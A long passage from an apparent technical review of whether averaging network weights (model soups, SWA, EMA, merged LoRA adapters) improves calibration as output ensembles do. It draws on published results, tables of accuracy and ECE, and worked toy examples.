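For each pair, Wortsman and colleagues varied α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and compared the soup with the logit ensemble on ImageNet and its five shifted versions. When they excluded models trained with the highest learning rate, the approximation correlated strongly with the true differences in both loss and error rate, and usually predicted correctly whether the soup or the ensemble would have the lower loss. These results cover only twelve of the 21 pairs, because the other nine include a model trained at that rate. They had not expected the approximation to be accurate for the excluded models, which end up far from their starting weights.

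However, they adjusted the soups' probabilities first. For every pair, α and test set, they chose the β that gave the soup the lowest log loss on that test set, and used the same β for the ensemble. In effect, they fitted each soup's temperature using the test set's correct labels, which someone using a model on unfamiliar data doesn't have.

This was reasonable because they wanted to predict the difference in error rate, which β doesn't affect, since changing it never changes an answer. Calibrating the ensemble instead of the soup gave very similar results in their preliminary experiments. But refitting β removes any general over- or underconfidence from the soup before the comparison.

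With β fixed at 1, which leaves the soup's own probabilities unchanged, the approximation was far worse at predicting the difference in error rate. If the soups had already been calibrated, the best β would have been close to 1 each time and refitting it would have made little difference. Many of the soups must therefore have been miscalibrated, although this doesn't show whether they were overconfident or underconfident. The analysis helps explain why soups and ensembles have similar accuracy, but it gives no reason to expect similar calibration.

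### Averaging the weights and outputs of the same networks

Kiss and colleagues compared weight averaging with both kinds of output ensemble on the same pairs of networks. These were their networks with reordered neurons, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and not fine-tuned from a shared model. For each method they chose the mixing proportions that gave the highest accuracy on held-out images. The results for fully trained networks were:

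| | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 94.96% | 3.3% | 0.235 |
| Weights averaged | 95.16% | 3.1% | 0.222 |
| Logits averaged | 95.79% | 2.6% | 0.185 |
| Probabilities averaged | 95.74% | 1.5% | 0.167 |

Averaging weights reduced ECE by about 0.2 points and raised accuracy by 0.2, so the higher accuracy alone could account for the better calibration. The same is true of averaging logits, which reduced ECE by 0.7 points and raised accuracy by 0.8. Averaging probabilities raised accuracy by a similar amount but reduced ECE by 1.8 points, too much for accuracy alone to explain.

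The ranking was different when training stopped after 60 of the 250 passes over the data. Averaging weights then cut ECE from 2.8% to 1.4%, matching logit averaging and beating the 2.0% from averaging probabilities. It also raised accuracy by 1.3 points, enough to explain most of the drop in ECE. The probability ensemble may have overcorrected, since its members' confidence and its own accuracy imply that it was overconfident by at most 0.7 points overall.

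Similar ECE did not mean similar predictions. Kiss and colleagues measured how far each mixture's class probabilities were from those of an equally weighted logit ensemble. Weight mixtures came only modestly closer to the ensemble as they moved away from either original network. They also found that a small step from one network towards the other multiplied all its logits by nearly the same constant, which acts like a temperature.

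These results have limited bearing on soups. The networks did not share pretraining, the test images had no distribution shift, and the most accurate weight mixtures were close to one of the original networks, typically with about a 10% share of the other. The results still show that mixing weights can improve accuracy slightly without bringing much of the calibration benefit of averaging probabilities.

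### Does a flatter minimum mean better calibration?

Another argument for expecting better calibration concerns the shape of the loss around the averaged weights. A solution is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it. Izmailov and colleagues moved the weights away from SWA and ordinary solutions in ten random directions and found that the loss rose more slowly around the SWA solution. They proposed this flatness as part of the reason for SWA's better accuracy. Their evidence for the benefit of flatness is about loss and error rates, so it does not establish that a flat solution also gives more cautious probabilities.

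Flatness depends partly on how a network stores a function. Zhang, Reid and Valle Pérez (2021), in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, point out that rescaling a network's weights can change many measures of flatness arbitrarily without changing any of its outputs. The two-weight network is an example. The networks (1, 4) and (2, 2) both have the logit 4x, so they are equally well calibrated on any data. Yet if sharpness is the sum of the second derivatives of the log loss with respect to w and v, which is

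(w² + v²) × x² × p(1 − p)

where p is the network's confidence, then (1, 4) is more than twice as sharp as (2, 2).

Overconfidence can make the loss flatter, because p(1 − p) approaches zero as confidence approaches 100%. At x = 1, the networks (1, 4) and (4, 1) each have a sharpness of 0.30. Their soup is more confident and about twelve times flatter, with a sharpness of 0.024. The formula gives the same sharpness whether the answer is right or wrong.

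Experiments on larger networks give mixed results. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, tracked sharpness and ECE while training a small network on CIFAR-10. On the training images, the two rose and fell together with every training algorithm tested. On test images, their correlation was 0.97 for ordinary stochastic gradient descent, 0.15 for AdamW and negative for the newer algorithm Muon. Wortsman and colleagues used AdamW to fine-tune CLIP. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for flat solutions by computing each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher, gave flatter solutions than ordinary training. But ECE on the training images changed in much the same way during training and peaked at a similar level.

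The best evidence for the opposing view also comes from SAM. In *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer on ImageNet and tested it on images with added impulse noise. SAM reduced ECE from 18.6% to 5.0% while accuracy rose from 24.3% to 28.9%. The gain in accuracy is too small to explain the drop in ECE, so SAM must have reduced the model's overconfidence.

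Tan and colleagues attribute this to the way SAM trains. They prove, under certain assumptions, that its loss includes a hidden penalty on extreme probabilities. Weight averaging happens after the gradient updates and adds no such penalty. Ensembling still improved the calibration of SAM networks on CIFAR-10 without distribution shift, where an ensemble of five had an ECE of 1.1%, compared with 3.2% for a single network.

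Flatness does not fully explain the accuracy of averaged models under shift either. Ramé and colleagues found that SAM's solutions were about as flat as those from averaging weights along a training run, but less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images. Combining the two methods gave even flatter solutions that were no more accurate than those from weight averaging alone. Ramé and colleagues also note that the theoretical bound linking flatness to accuracy under shift has a separate term for the size of the shift, which flatness does not reduce.

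### One averaged network does not average over many

The Bayesian argument starts from the idea that the training data do not determine a single correct set of weights. Many sets fit the data, and a Bayesian prediction averages the probabilities of all of them, weighted by how plausible each one is:

p(class | input) = average over plausible θ of p(class | input, θ)

This is a probability ensemble with a very large number of members, so it loses confidence where they disagree.

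In the SWA paper, Izmailov and colleagues cite a result that, under simplifying assumptions, training with a constant learning rate draws weights from a Gaussian distribution centred on the minimum of the loss. In a space with millions of dimensions, nearly all draws from a Gaussian lie close to the surface of a sphere around its centre. Averaging them gives a point inside the sphere, where the probability density is higher. This may explain why the average is a good network, but averaging the weights also discards the spread of the distribution, and that spread is what lowers confidence in the Bayesian prediction.

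Suppose a classifier's log-odds are θx, and the training data leave three equally plausible values of θ: −1, 1 and 3. Their average is 1.

| Input | Confidence with the average θ | Average of the three probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 73.1% | 65.1% |
| x = 5 | 99.3% | 66.7% |

If the training inputs were all close to zero, x = 5 is a severe shift. One of the three classifiers confidently disagrees with the other two there, so the average of their probabilities stays at two thirds. The classifier with the averaged weight is almost certain. Because the log-odds are linear in θ, this soup exactly equals a logit ensemble, so the difference in confidence would remain even if the approximation at the start of this section were perfect.

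Methods that use the Bayesian argument to improve calibration therefore keep more than one network. SWAG, for instance, draws many networks from a distribution around the SWA solution and averages their probabilities. *ReForge* (2026) does something similar for merged models. It estimates a distribution over merged weights, draws several versions of one weight matrix near the end of the network, and averages the softmax outputs of the resulting models. According to the paper, the shape of that distribution helps calibration while preserving most of the accuracy of the single most probable model. The improvement again comes from averaging outputs, which requires running at least the last part of the network once for each version.

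## Do soups of separately fine-tuned models become better calibrated?

Wortsman and colleagues found that a uniform soup of 20 models improved accuracy but not calibration, while an output ensemble of the same models improved both. They made the models by fine-tuning the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP 20 times with the same settings and different random seeds.

The 20 models had to be trained with identical settings because training settings affect confidence. With different settings, some models would have been better calibrated than others, and the apparent effect of averaging would have depended on which single model the soup was compared with. Wortsman and colleagues measured calibration using ECE with equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions. With equal-width bins, a confident model's predictions fall mostly into the top one or two, and the rest may hold too few to give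 reliable accuracies.

In *Model soups*, Wortsman and colleagues write in a figure caption that soups do not improve calibration, but in their discussion of limitations they write only that soups do not improve it substantially, which would allow for a small improvement. They describe the direction of the result without quoting ECE values or naming test sets, so their account does not show how a soup's calibration changes as distribution shift becomes more severe.

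### If accuracy rises and ECE does not fall

A gain in accuracy with no gain in calibration suggests that confidence rose too, as in the earlier made-up example where accuracy improved but overconfidence stayed the same. By contrast, an ensemble that averages probabilities is never more confident than its members are on average.

However, the ensembles in *Model soups* average logits, so that guarantee does not explain their better calibration. The result also fits poorly with the idea that soups imitate logit ensembles, since both methods improved accuracy but only the ensembles improved calibration. The first-order match between a soup and a logit ensemble should be good here, because models that differ only in their random seed are among the most similar that anyone would put in a soup.

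Wortsman and colleagues repeated the comparison with members that they had first calibrated by temperature scaling. One way to build a temperature T into a network is to divide the weights and biases of its last layer by T, because the logits are linear in that layer. If every member needs the same temperature, averaging their last layers gives

(1/k) Σ (Wₘ / T) = (1/T) × (1/k) Σ Wₘ

so a soup of calibrated models is the original soup with all its logits divided by T. It is well calibrated only if it needs the same correction as its members. Calibrating the models first had no effect on the accuracy of either the soup or the ensemble. That fits nearly equal temperatures, since dividing all logits by one number never changes an answer.

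*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) also found ensembling to be among the most effective ways to keep image classifiers calibrated under shift. Combining it with fine-tuning from foundation models (large pretrained networks such as CLIP) gave the best calibration overall. Under shift, calibrating the members before ensembling worked better than calibrating the ensemble afterwards.

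This seems to conflict with Rahaman and Thiery's finding that calibrating the members first made the ensemble much worse on CIFAR-100, but they tested without distribution shift. Members calibrated on ordinary images are usually overconfident again on shifted ones, so the ensemble's lower confidence offsets their overconfidence instead of making the ensemble underconfident.

### Accuracy favours the soup

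On accuracy alone, soups look like a full replacement for ensembles. Besides the CLIP comparison above, Wortsman and colleagues compared soups and ensembles of two other networks fine-tuned on ImageNet: ViT-G/14, a large vision network pretrained on the JFT-3B image collection, and BASIC-L, which learned from images and text as CLIP did. The CLIP ensemble in the table averaged the logits of all the fine-tuned models, while the other two included only greedily selected models.

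| Network and number of fine-tuned models | Test data | Best single model | Greedy soup | Logit ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 72 models | ImageNet | 80.38% | 81.03% | 81.19% |
| | Five shifts | 47.83% | 50.75% | 50.77% |
| ViT-G/14, 58 models | ImageNet | 90.72% | 90.94% | 90.93% |
| | Five shifts | 84.38% | 85.02% | 84.33% |
| BASIC-L, 20 models | ImageNet | 90.83% | 90.98% | 91.02% |
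| | Five shifts | 85.63% | 86.40% | 86.20% |

On ImageNet, the soup and the ensemble differed in accuracy by at most 0.16 points. Under shift, they tied for CLIP, and the soup was more accurate for the other two networks. Selecting the CLIP ensemble greedily raised its accuracy to 81.90% on ImageNet but lowered it to 49.44% under shift, 1.3 points below the soup. For ViT-G/14, the ensemble was significantly less accurate than the soup on every shifted test set except ImageNet-V2. For random pairs of CLIP models, ensembles were often slightly more accurate on ImageNet and soups more accurate under shift.

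So a developer who chooses by accuracy has good reason to pick the soup for unfamiliar data, but an ensemble's lower confidence is most useful on such data.

The soup's higher accuracy alone would not remove much overconfidence. Under shift, the CLIP greedy soup was 2.9 points more accurate than the best single model, so with the same confidence it would be 2.9 points less overconfident. The ensembles of fine-tuned image networks that Seligmann and colleagues tested were 12 to 26 points less overconfident than single networks, mostly because they were less confident. Wortsman and colleagues made soups of a larger CLIP network for two of the same tasks, FMoW and iWildCam, and accuracy again improved. The mean confidence of those soups on the same test images would show whether they remove any of the overconfidence that ensembles remove.

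### Greedy soups mix confident and cautious models

The 20-seed experiment used uniform soups of models trained with the same settings, but the greedy soups in the table mix models trained with different settings. The 72 CLIP models varied in learning rate, weight decay, training length, data augmentation and label smoothing. For ALIGN, another image-text model, the settings also included mixup. Label smoothing and mixup both tend to make a network less confident. The greedy recipe kept only five of the 72 CLIP models and five of the 12 ALIGN models, so the soup's confidence could depend heavily on which five it kept.

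Suppose a soup combines one model trained without label smoothing and one trained with it. On a two-class input, the first has log-odds of 6 (99.8% confidence) and the second has log-odds of 2 (88.1%). Their average confidence is 93.9%. If the soup matches the logit ensemble, its log-odds are 4 and its confidence is 98.2%, much closer to the first model's. Adding a less confident model to a soup may therefore lower the soup's confidence less than averaging the models' probabilities would.

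The order in which the recipe considers the models also affects the result. When Wortsman and colleagues used three random orders instead of starting with the most accurate model, the CLIP soups averaged 80.79% accuracy on ImageNet and 51.30% under shift. These figures are close to those for the usual order, although the soups may contain different models. The recipe does not ensure that their confidence is equally close.

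Selecting by accuracy may even work against good confidence estimates. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) compares uniform and greedy averages of weights saved late in one training run. Both improved the network's confidence estimates, but the uniform average improved them more, despite slightly lower accuracy. The paper attributes this to greedy selection's emphasis on accuracy, since a more accurate network can have less reliable confidence. It mainly examines whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which a network can do well even when it is badly calibrated. Weights from a single run are also likely to be more alike than those of separately fine-tuned models, so the result is only suggestive for soups.

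On the other hand, mixed settings could make a soup's calibration better than the 20 seeds suggest. For pairs of CLIP models, Wortsman and colleagues measured the angle between the changes that fine-tuning had made to the weights, θ₁ − θ₀ and θ₂ − θ₀. They compared this angle with the benefit of averaging:

accuracy of (½θ₁ + ½θ₂) − ½ (accuracy of θ₁ + accuracy of θ₂)

Averaging helped more when the angle between models was larger, and varying the fine-tuning settings made larger angles possible. Models that differ only in their seed may therefore gain less accuracy from averaging than models fine-tuned with different settings. If confidence stayed the same, a larger gain in accuracy would reduce overconfidence more.

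No one appears to have published a measurement of a greedy soup's ECE under distribution shift, so it is not known which of these effects is strongest.

### Skin cancer images from other clinics

There is one clear report of better calibration from a soup under a real shift. In *Model soups improve performance of dermoscopic skin cancer classifiers*, Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned networks to distinguish melanomas from nevi (moles) in magnified photographs of skin. They used seven image resolutions and averaged the weights of the resulting models. The soups improved both classification and calibration on images from other clinics, and maintained performance on held-out images without this shift.

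Maron and colleagues also found that the soups improved performance on slightly perturbed images but left it about the same on corrupted ones.

Their result shows that soups can improve calibration. However, the soups also classified the external images more accurately, which may account for some of the improvement. The result also does not show that a soup is as well calibrated as an ensemble of the same networks, the comparison Wortsman and colleagues made.

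The choice of members may also explain part of the difference. Images at different resolutions show the same lesion in different amounts of detail, so models trained on them may make more varied mistakes than models that differ only in their random seed. Averaging their weights could then cancel some errors that all 20 of Wortsman and colleagues' models shared. Testing this would require making both kinds of soup from the same pretrained network and comparing their confidence on the same images.

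*Improving Predictive Performance and Calibration by Weight Fusion in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) presents weight averaging as an alternative to ensembles that needs less compute, for networks that label every pixel of an image. As the title indicates, it too links weight averaging to both better predictions and better calibration, so the two gains are again hard to separate. According to the paper, weight averaging usually combines intermediate versions of one model instead of separately trained models.

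### Text classifiers and adapters

For language models, the evidence on soups is thinner and mostly concerns task performance. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 32 models for each of four text classification tasks, using the pretrained language models BERT and T5. The greedy soups scored 0 to 0.7 points higher than the best single model for BERT and 0.1 to 0.8 points higher for T5. These scores come from the tasks' own validation sets and measure how well the models classify text, not how confident they are.

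Small calibration gains would be unsurprising if fine-tuned text models mostly agree. In Seligmann and colleagues' experiments, ensembles of DistilBERT models lost only about half a point of confidence under shift. A soup of such models could match the ensemble almost perfectly and still be nearly as overconfident as its members.

Ensembles of adapters have done better. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and trains an adapter made of two much smaller matrices, B and A, so that the fine-tuned matrix is W + BA. In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) trained an ensemble of adapters from different random starts. They found that ensembling consistently improved accuracy and uncertainty estimates, including when combined with other regularization methods (ways to keep a network from fitting its training data too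 closely).

Adapters also weaken the argument that soups save memory, because a developer can keep many adapters in memory with a single copy of the large pretrained network. Each adapter still needs its own forward pass, however.

Wang and colleagues combined the adapters as an ensemble, so their results do not show what happens to confidence when a developer merges the adapters into one network. There is also more than one way to merge them. Averaging the full weight matrices of two fine-tuned models gives

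W + ½ (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)

which is an ordinary soup. Averaging the small matrices separately gives

W + ¼ (B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)

The products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ appear in neither original model. If the adapters started from different random values, there is no reason to expect these products to be useful. A study of merged adapters would therefore need to state which average it used for readers to compare its calibration results with those for soups.

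### Another meaning of "calibration"

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 describe methods for "calibrating" merged models, but they use the word in a different sense. Most of them merge models fine-tuned on different tasks, which lowers accuracy far more than averaging models fine-tuned on the same task. In an experiment on 20 image classification tasks in *FeatCal* (2026), the separate fine-tuned models averaged 93.1% accuracy on their own tasks, a plain average of their weights scored 71.2%, and the pretrained network scored 65.6%.

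These calibration methods are meant to recover the lost accuracy. In the same experiment, an existing correction called ProbSurgery raised the averaged model's accuracy from 71.2% to 85.2%. *FeatCal* also measures how closely a corrected model's internal features match those of the separate models, and compares that match with the gain in accuracy. Its title refers to calibrating these features, not the model's confidence.

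*Error-Subspace Calibration for Multi-Task Model Merging* (2026) evaluates several such methods on CLIP and on RoBERTa, a language model. Each merged network combines eight models, and each method receives 64 input examples per task. A method succeeds if it brings the merged network's performance closer to that of the separate models.

*MAGIC* (2025) applies "magnitude calibration" to merged versions of Llama-2-7B. This raised the average score on a test of instruction following and one of school mathematics from 43.2 to 51.2.

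None of these scores shows whether the merged model's confidence matches its accuracy.

### Soups of networks with no shared start

Soups usually depend on shared pretrained weights to keep their members in the same basin. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tried averaging graph neural networks without that common start, training the five networks in each ensemble from different random weights. Graph neural networks process data about linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule or the junctions in a road network, and each layer updates an item using information from its neighbours.

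The five networks gave such similar predictions that even averaging their probabilities helped little. The table shows the three classification datasets from the main comparison. The task is to classify each node in a graph for CiteSeer and Tolokers2, and a whole molecule for MolHIV.

| | Accuracy, single network → ensemble | ECE, single network → ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 71.0% → 71.1% | 14.2% → 14.1% |
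| Tolokers2 | 85.4% → 85.6% | 7.9% → 7.7% |
| MolHIV | 97.0% → 97.2% | 5.7% → 5.4% |

Distribution shift did not make the networks disagree much either. Vieira and colleagues split two of their datasets so that the test items came from more tightly connected parts of the graph than the training items. The networks became less accurate, but ensembling them raised the likelihood of the correct test labels by less than 3%.

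The soups generally did worse than a single network, whereas they should have performed about as well as their members if similar predictions implied similar weights. On the classification tasks, even the best soup was less accurate than the worst single network, and the soups' log loss worsened more than their accuracy. On the regression tasks, the soups were about as inaccurate as a baseline that gives the same prediction for every input.

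Vieira and colleagues attribute this failure to the problem in the earlier toy network with swapped neurons. So agreement between models does not show that their weights are safe to average.

The soup's log loss did improve on one dataset, a 5% sample of the molecules in QM9. But the soup gave almost the same uncertainty for every molecule, so its estimates didn't help distinguish reliable predictions from unreliable ones.

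ECE can be just as misleading when averaging damages a network this badly. On CiteSeer, a baseline that ignores its input was only 7.7% accurate but had an ECE of 6.9%, less than half that of the trained networks. A soup that had lost nearly everything its members learned could therefore appear better calibrated than they are.

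## Does averaging along one training run improve calibration?

A developer with only one training run can still average weights by combining checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during the run. Networks averaged this way, using stochastic weight averaging (SWA) or an exponential moving average (EMA), are usually less overconfident than ordinarily trained networks on images similar to their training data. Under distribution shift, SWA barely improved the calibration of image classifiers and made a fine-tuned language model much more overconfident.

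Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) compared SWA with SWAG (SWA-Gaussian), which starts from the same checkpoints but averages outputs, in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. They trained their CIFAR networks from scratch for 300 epochs (passes over the training data) and saved a checkpoint after each epoch from the 161st onwards, so each average covers 140 checkpoints. For ImageNet, they took networks already trained on that dataset and trained them for ten more epochs at a constant learning rate, saving four checkpoints per epoch. This was further training on the same task, not fine-tuning for a new one.

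SWA averages the checkpoints and uses the resulting network. SWAG also records how much each weight varied between checkpoints, and uses the last K checkpoints to estimate which weights moved together. These two records, Σ(diag) and Σ(low-rank), describe a Gaussian distribution of weights centred on the SWA network:

θ̃ ~ N(θ(SWA), ½ (Σ(diag) + Σ(low-rank)))

The factor of ½ is there because both terms include the variance of the weights. SWAG then draws S networks from this distribution and averages their probabilities:

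p(class | input) = (1/S) Σ p(class | input, θ̃ₛ)

Maddox and colleagues used S = 30, so each prediction takes 30 forward passes. SWAG is therefore a probability ensemble and is never more confident than its sampled networks are on average, a guarantee that SWA lacks. *MultiSWA* and *MultiSWAG* repeat the whole procedure over several training runs and average the outputs.

*Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2023) makes the same distinction, using SWA as a baseline to test whether SWAG justifies its extra computation.

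### Results on familiar images

The table compares ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with SWA and SWAG on test images without a distribution shift.

| Test data and network | Accuracy, SGD → SWA | ECE, SGD | ECE, SWA | ECE, SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 93.2% → 93.6% | 4.8% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | 95.5% → 96.1% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 96.4% → 96.5% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
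| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 73.2% → 74.3% | 18.7% | 15.1% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | 78.5% → 80.2% | 10.1% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 80.8% → 82.4% | 4.8% | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 77.8% → 78.6% | 5.5% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.4% → 78.9% | 4.8% | 6.1% | 2.8% |

SWA improved accuracy in all eight cases and ECE in six. For PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-10 and DenseNet-161 on ImageNet, the gain in accuracy was large enough to explain the whole drop in ECE. In the other four cases where ECE improved, it fell by more than accuracy rose, so the SWA networks were probably less confident as well.

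In the two remaining cases, SWA raised both accuracy and ECE. These SWA networks were probably overconfident, since SWAG reduced their ECE and averaging probabilities tends to lower confidence. If the SGD and SWA versions of WideResNet on CIFAR-100 were both overconfident in every bin, each version's mean confidence equaled its accuracy plus its ECE, and SWA raised mean confidence from about 86% to 89%.

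SWAG's accuracy was always within half a point of SWA's, so its lower ECE must come almost entirely from lower confidence.

### From CIFAR-10 to STL-10

Maddox and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10-trained networks under distribution shift using STL-10, which has similar classes but a different distribution of images. They call this transfer learning, although they did not train the networks on STL-10.

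| Network | Accuracy, SGD → SWA | ECE, SGD | ECE, SWA | ECE, SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 72.4% → 71.9% | 21.5% | 20.8% | 14.6% |
| PreResNet-164 | 75.6% → 76.0% | 17.6% | 17.4% | 11.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 76.8% → 77.5% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 10.2% |

SWA reduced ECE by 0.2 to 1.5 points, and higher accuracy accounts for half of the largest drop. SWAG reduced ECE by about a third, but the networks were still badly calibrated. Temperature scaling barely changed the SWA networks' ECE, which remained between 13.7% and 20.9%.

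SWA looks much better when measured by log loss. For VGG-16, log loss fell from 1.65 to 1.40, although accuracy fell slightly and ECE hardly changed. This may be because log loss is very sensitive to extreme mistakes. If a network raises the probability of the true class from 0.01% to 0.1%, its log loss on that image falls by 2.3, but it may still be over 99% confident in the wrong answer. A reader who saw only log loss could therefore conclude that SWA had fixed much of the overconfidence here.

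SWA also made unfamiliar classes harder to detect. Maddox and colleagues trained a WideResNet on five CIFAR-10 classes, tested it on all ten, and measured how much its uncertainty differed between the familiar and unfamiliar classes. The difference was 3.14 for SGD, 3.31 for SWAG and 1.68 for SWA. Users often rely on uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs, although this is a separate property from calibration.

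### Averaging the same checkpoints in two ways

Maddox and colleagues also averaged the outputs of the SGD checkpoints they had used to build SWAG, which allows a direct comparison of weight and output averaging along the same run. The table gives log loss on CIFAR-100.

| Network | Ordinary SGD | Weights averaged (SWA) | Outputs averaged | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.73 | 1.28 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
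| PreResNet-164 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Averaging outputs was much better for VGG-16, but averaging weights was better for the two larger networks. This is probably because individual checkpoints from training with large steps are noisy. Averaging their weights gives a network nearer the centre of the region, whereas averaging outputs still relies on the noisy networks' predictions. SWAG does both, since it samples networks around the averaged weights and then averages their outputs.

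These figures do not separate accuracy from calibration, but Maddox and colleagues report that ECE followed the same pattern as log loss when they compared SWAG with the output average. So averaging outputs does not always give the best-calibrated predictions, even when the models come from the same run.

### Why the last checkpoint may be more overconfident

Late in training, a network already classifies most of its training images correctly, but it can still reduce its log loss on them by becoming more confident. With two classes, raising the log-odds of a correct answer from 4 to 8 increases confidence from 98.2% to 99.97% and cuts the log loss from 0.018 to 0.0003, without changing the answer. If the network also becomes more confident on test images, including those it gets wrong, it becomes more overconfident.

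Ordinary training ends with a very low learning rate, which lets the network settle into such a solution. SWA and EMA can stop at a higher learning rate, because averaging removes much of the noise that large steps leave in the weights. Averaging n checkpoints would divide the variance of this noise by n if the noise in each were independent, but neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the reduction is smaller. Averaging also can't remove mistakes that all the checkpoints share, which may be why SWA did so little on STL-10.

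Some evidence supports this account. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* found that, late in the training of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones even as accuracy rose. Combining SWA with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) largely prevented this. Morales-Brotons and colleagues trained a network on a version of CIFAR-100 with about 40% of its labels wrong. The EMA network's accuracy on correctly labelled test images reached 65.2% after 100 epochs, then fell to 55.5% as the learning rate dropped and the network memorized the wrong labels.

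If training continues until the learning rate is almost zero, the weights barely move and the EMA network becomes the same as the SGD network. Averaging then has no effect on calibration or anything else. The benefit of EMA therefore depends on when training stops.

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) addresses overconfidence during training instead of averaging weights afterwards. On corrupted CIFAR images, its method, early uncertainty anchored calibration, had lower ECE than most alternatives at every level of corruption. The paper also tests it on a fine-tuned Llama3-8B under distribution shift.

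### EMA and early stopping

Morales-Brotons and colleagues measured the calibration of EMA on five network-dataset pairs, training from scratch and testing without distribution shift. They used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy, SGD → EMA | ECE, SGD → EMA | ECE after temperature scaling, SGD → EMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.8% → 76.3% | 11.8% → 9.5% | 4.7% → 3.1% |
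| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 70.6% → 70.5% | 20.6% → 8.1% | 12.2% → 3.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 79.3% → 80.1% | 6.4% → 6.2% | 5.6% → 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.5% → 95.0% | 3.6% → 2.0% | 2.0% → 1.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 63.7% → 65.8% | 12.6% → 8.9% | 3.4% → 3.6% |

VGG-16 gives the clearest evidence that EMA can improve calibration without improving accuracy. Its ECE fell by more than 12 points while its accuracy stayed the same. On these familiar images, an SGD network with temperature scaling had a lower ECE than an EMA network without it in three of the five cases, and the same ECE in one. Combining EMA with temperature scaling usually worked best.

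However, the EMA and SGD networks also differed in how long they were trained. Morales-Brotons and colleagues took each EMA network from the epoch with the lowest log loss on held-out images, which always came before three quarters of the planned training was complete, but they trained the SGD baseline to the end. Log loss penalizes overconfidence, so choosing the epoch this way could improve calibration by itself. Isolating the effect of averaging would require a comparison with an SGD network stopped by the same rule.

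Morales-Brotons and colleagues suggest that EMA improves uncertainty estimates because it combines a diverse set of solutions. But EMA merges these solutions into one network, which cannot lower its confidence on an input by averaging conflicting predictions. Less noise in the weights and earlier stopping seem more plausible explanations.

### Ranking answers by confidence

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* tested SWA on networks that were all trained from scratch, starting SWA from the checkpoint at epoch 120. On CIFAR-10 without distribution shift, SWA reduced ECE from 3.8% to 1.1% for ResNet-110, from 2.5% to 1.1% for WideResNet and from 2.8% to 1.0% for DenseNet. ResNet-110 and DenseNet became slightly less accurate, so higher accuracy cannot explain their better calibration. On CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 15.0% to 4.4% for ResNet-110 and from 8.0% to 4.3% for DenseNet, but stayed at 7.1%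 for WideResNet.

The comparison of uniform and greedy averaging, mentioned earlier in connection with soups, used checkpoints of a ResNet-110 saved after epoch 100. It reports accuracy and four measures of ranking, but no measure of calibration:

- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.
- FPR95 is the share of wrong answers accepted when the confidence threshold is low enough to accept 95% of right ones.
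- AURC is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds. The table multiplies it by 1,000.
- E-AURC is AURC minus the lowest value possible at the network's accuracy.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 | AURC | E-AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 94.30% | 90.13% | 43.33% | 9.52 | 7.87 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform average | 94.52% | 93.65% | 40.04% | 5.46 | 3.92 |
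| CIFAR-10, greedy average | 94.68% | 93.14% | 41.59% | 5.59 | 4.15 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary network | 73.30% | 84.91% | 65.65% | 89.05 | 49.71 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform average | 75.39% | 86.74% | 63.64% | 70.32 | 37.18 |
| CIFAR-100, greedy average | 75.44% | 86.62% | 64.52% | 70.54 | 37.54 |

Higher is better for accuracy and AUROC, and lower is better for the rest. Uniform averaging ranked answers slightly better than greedy averaging on both datasets, though on CIFAR-100 the difference in AUROC was smaller than the variation between runs. The difference between the two methods was much smaller than the improvement of either over the ordinary network. Halving the confidence of every answer would leave all four ranking measures unchanged, so this table can't show whether either average was better calibrated.

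The paper's tests on corrupted images also measure ranking, and they cover only SWA combined with SAM. On corrupted CIFAR-10, this combination raised ResNet-110's AUROC from 79.9% to 85.2%.

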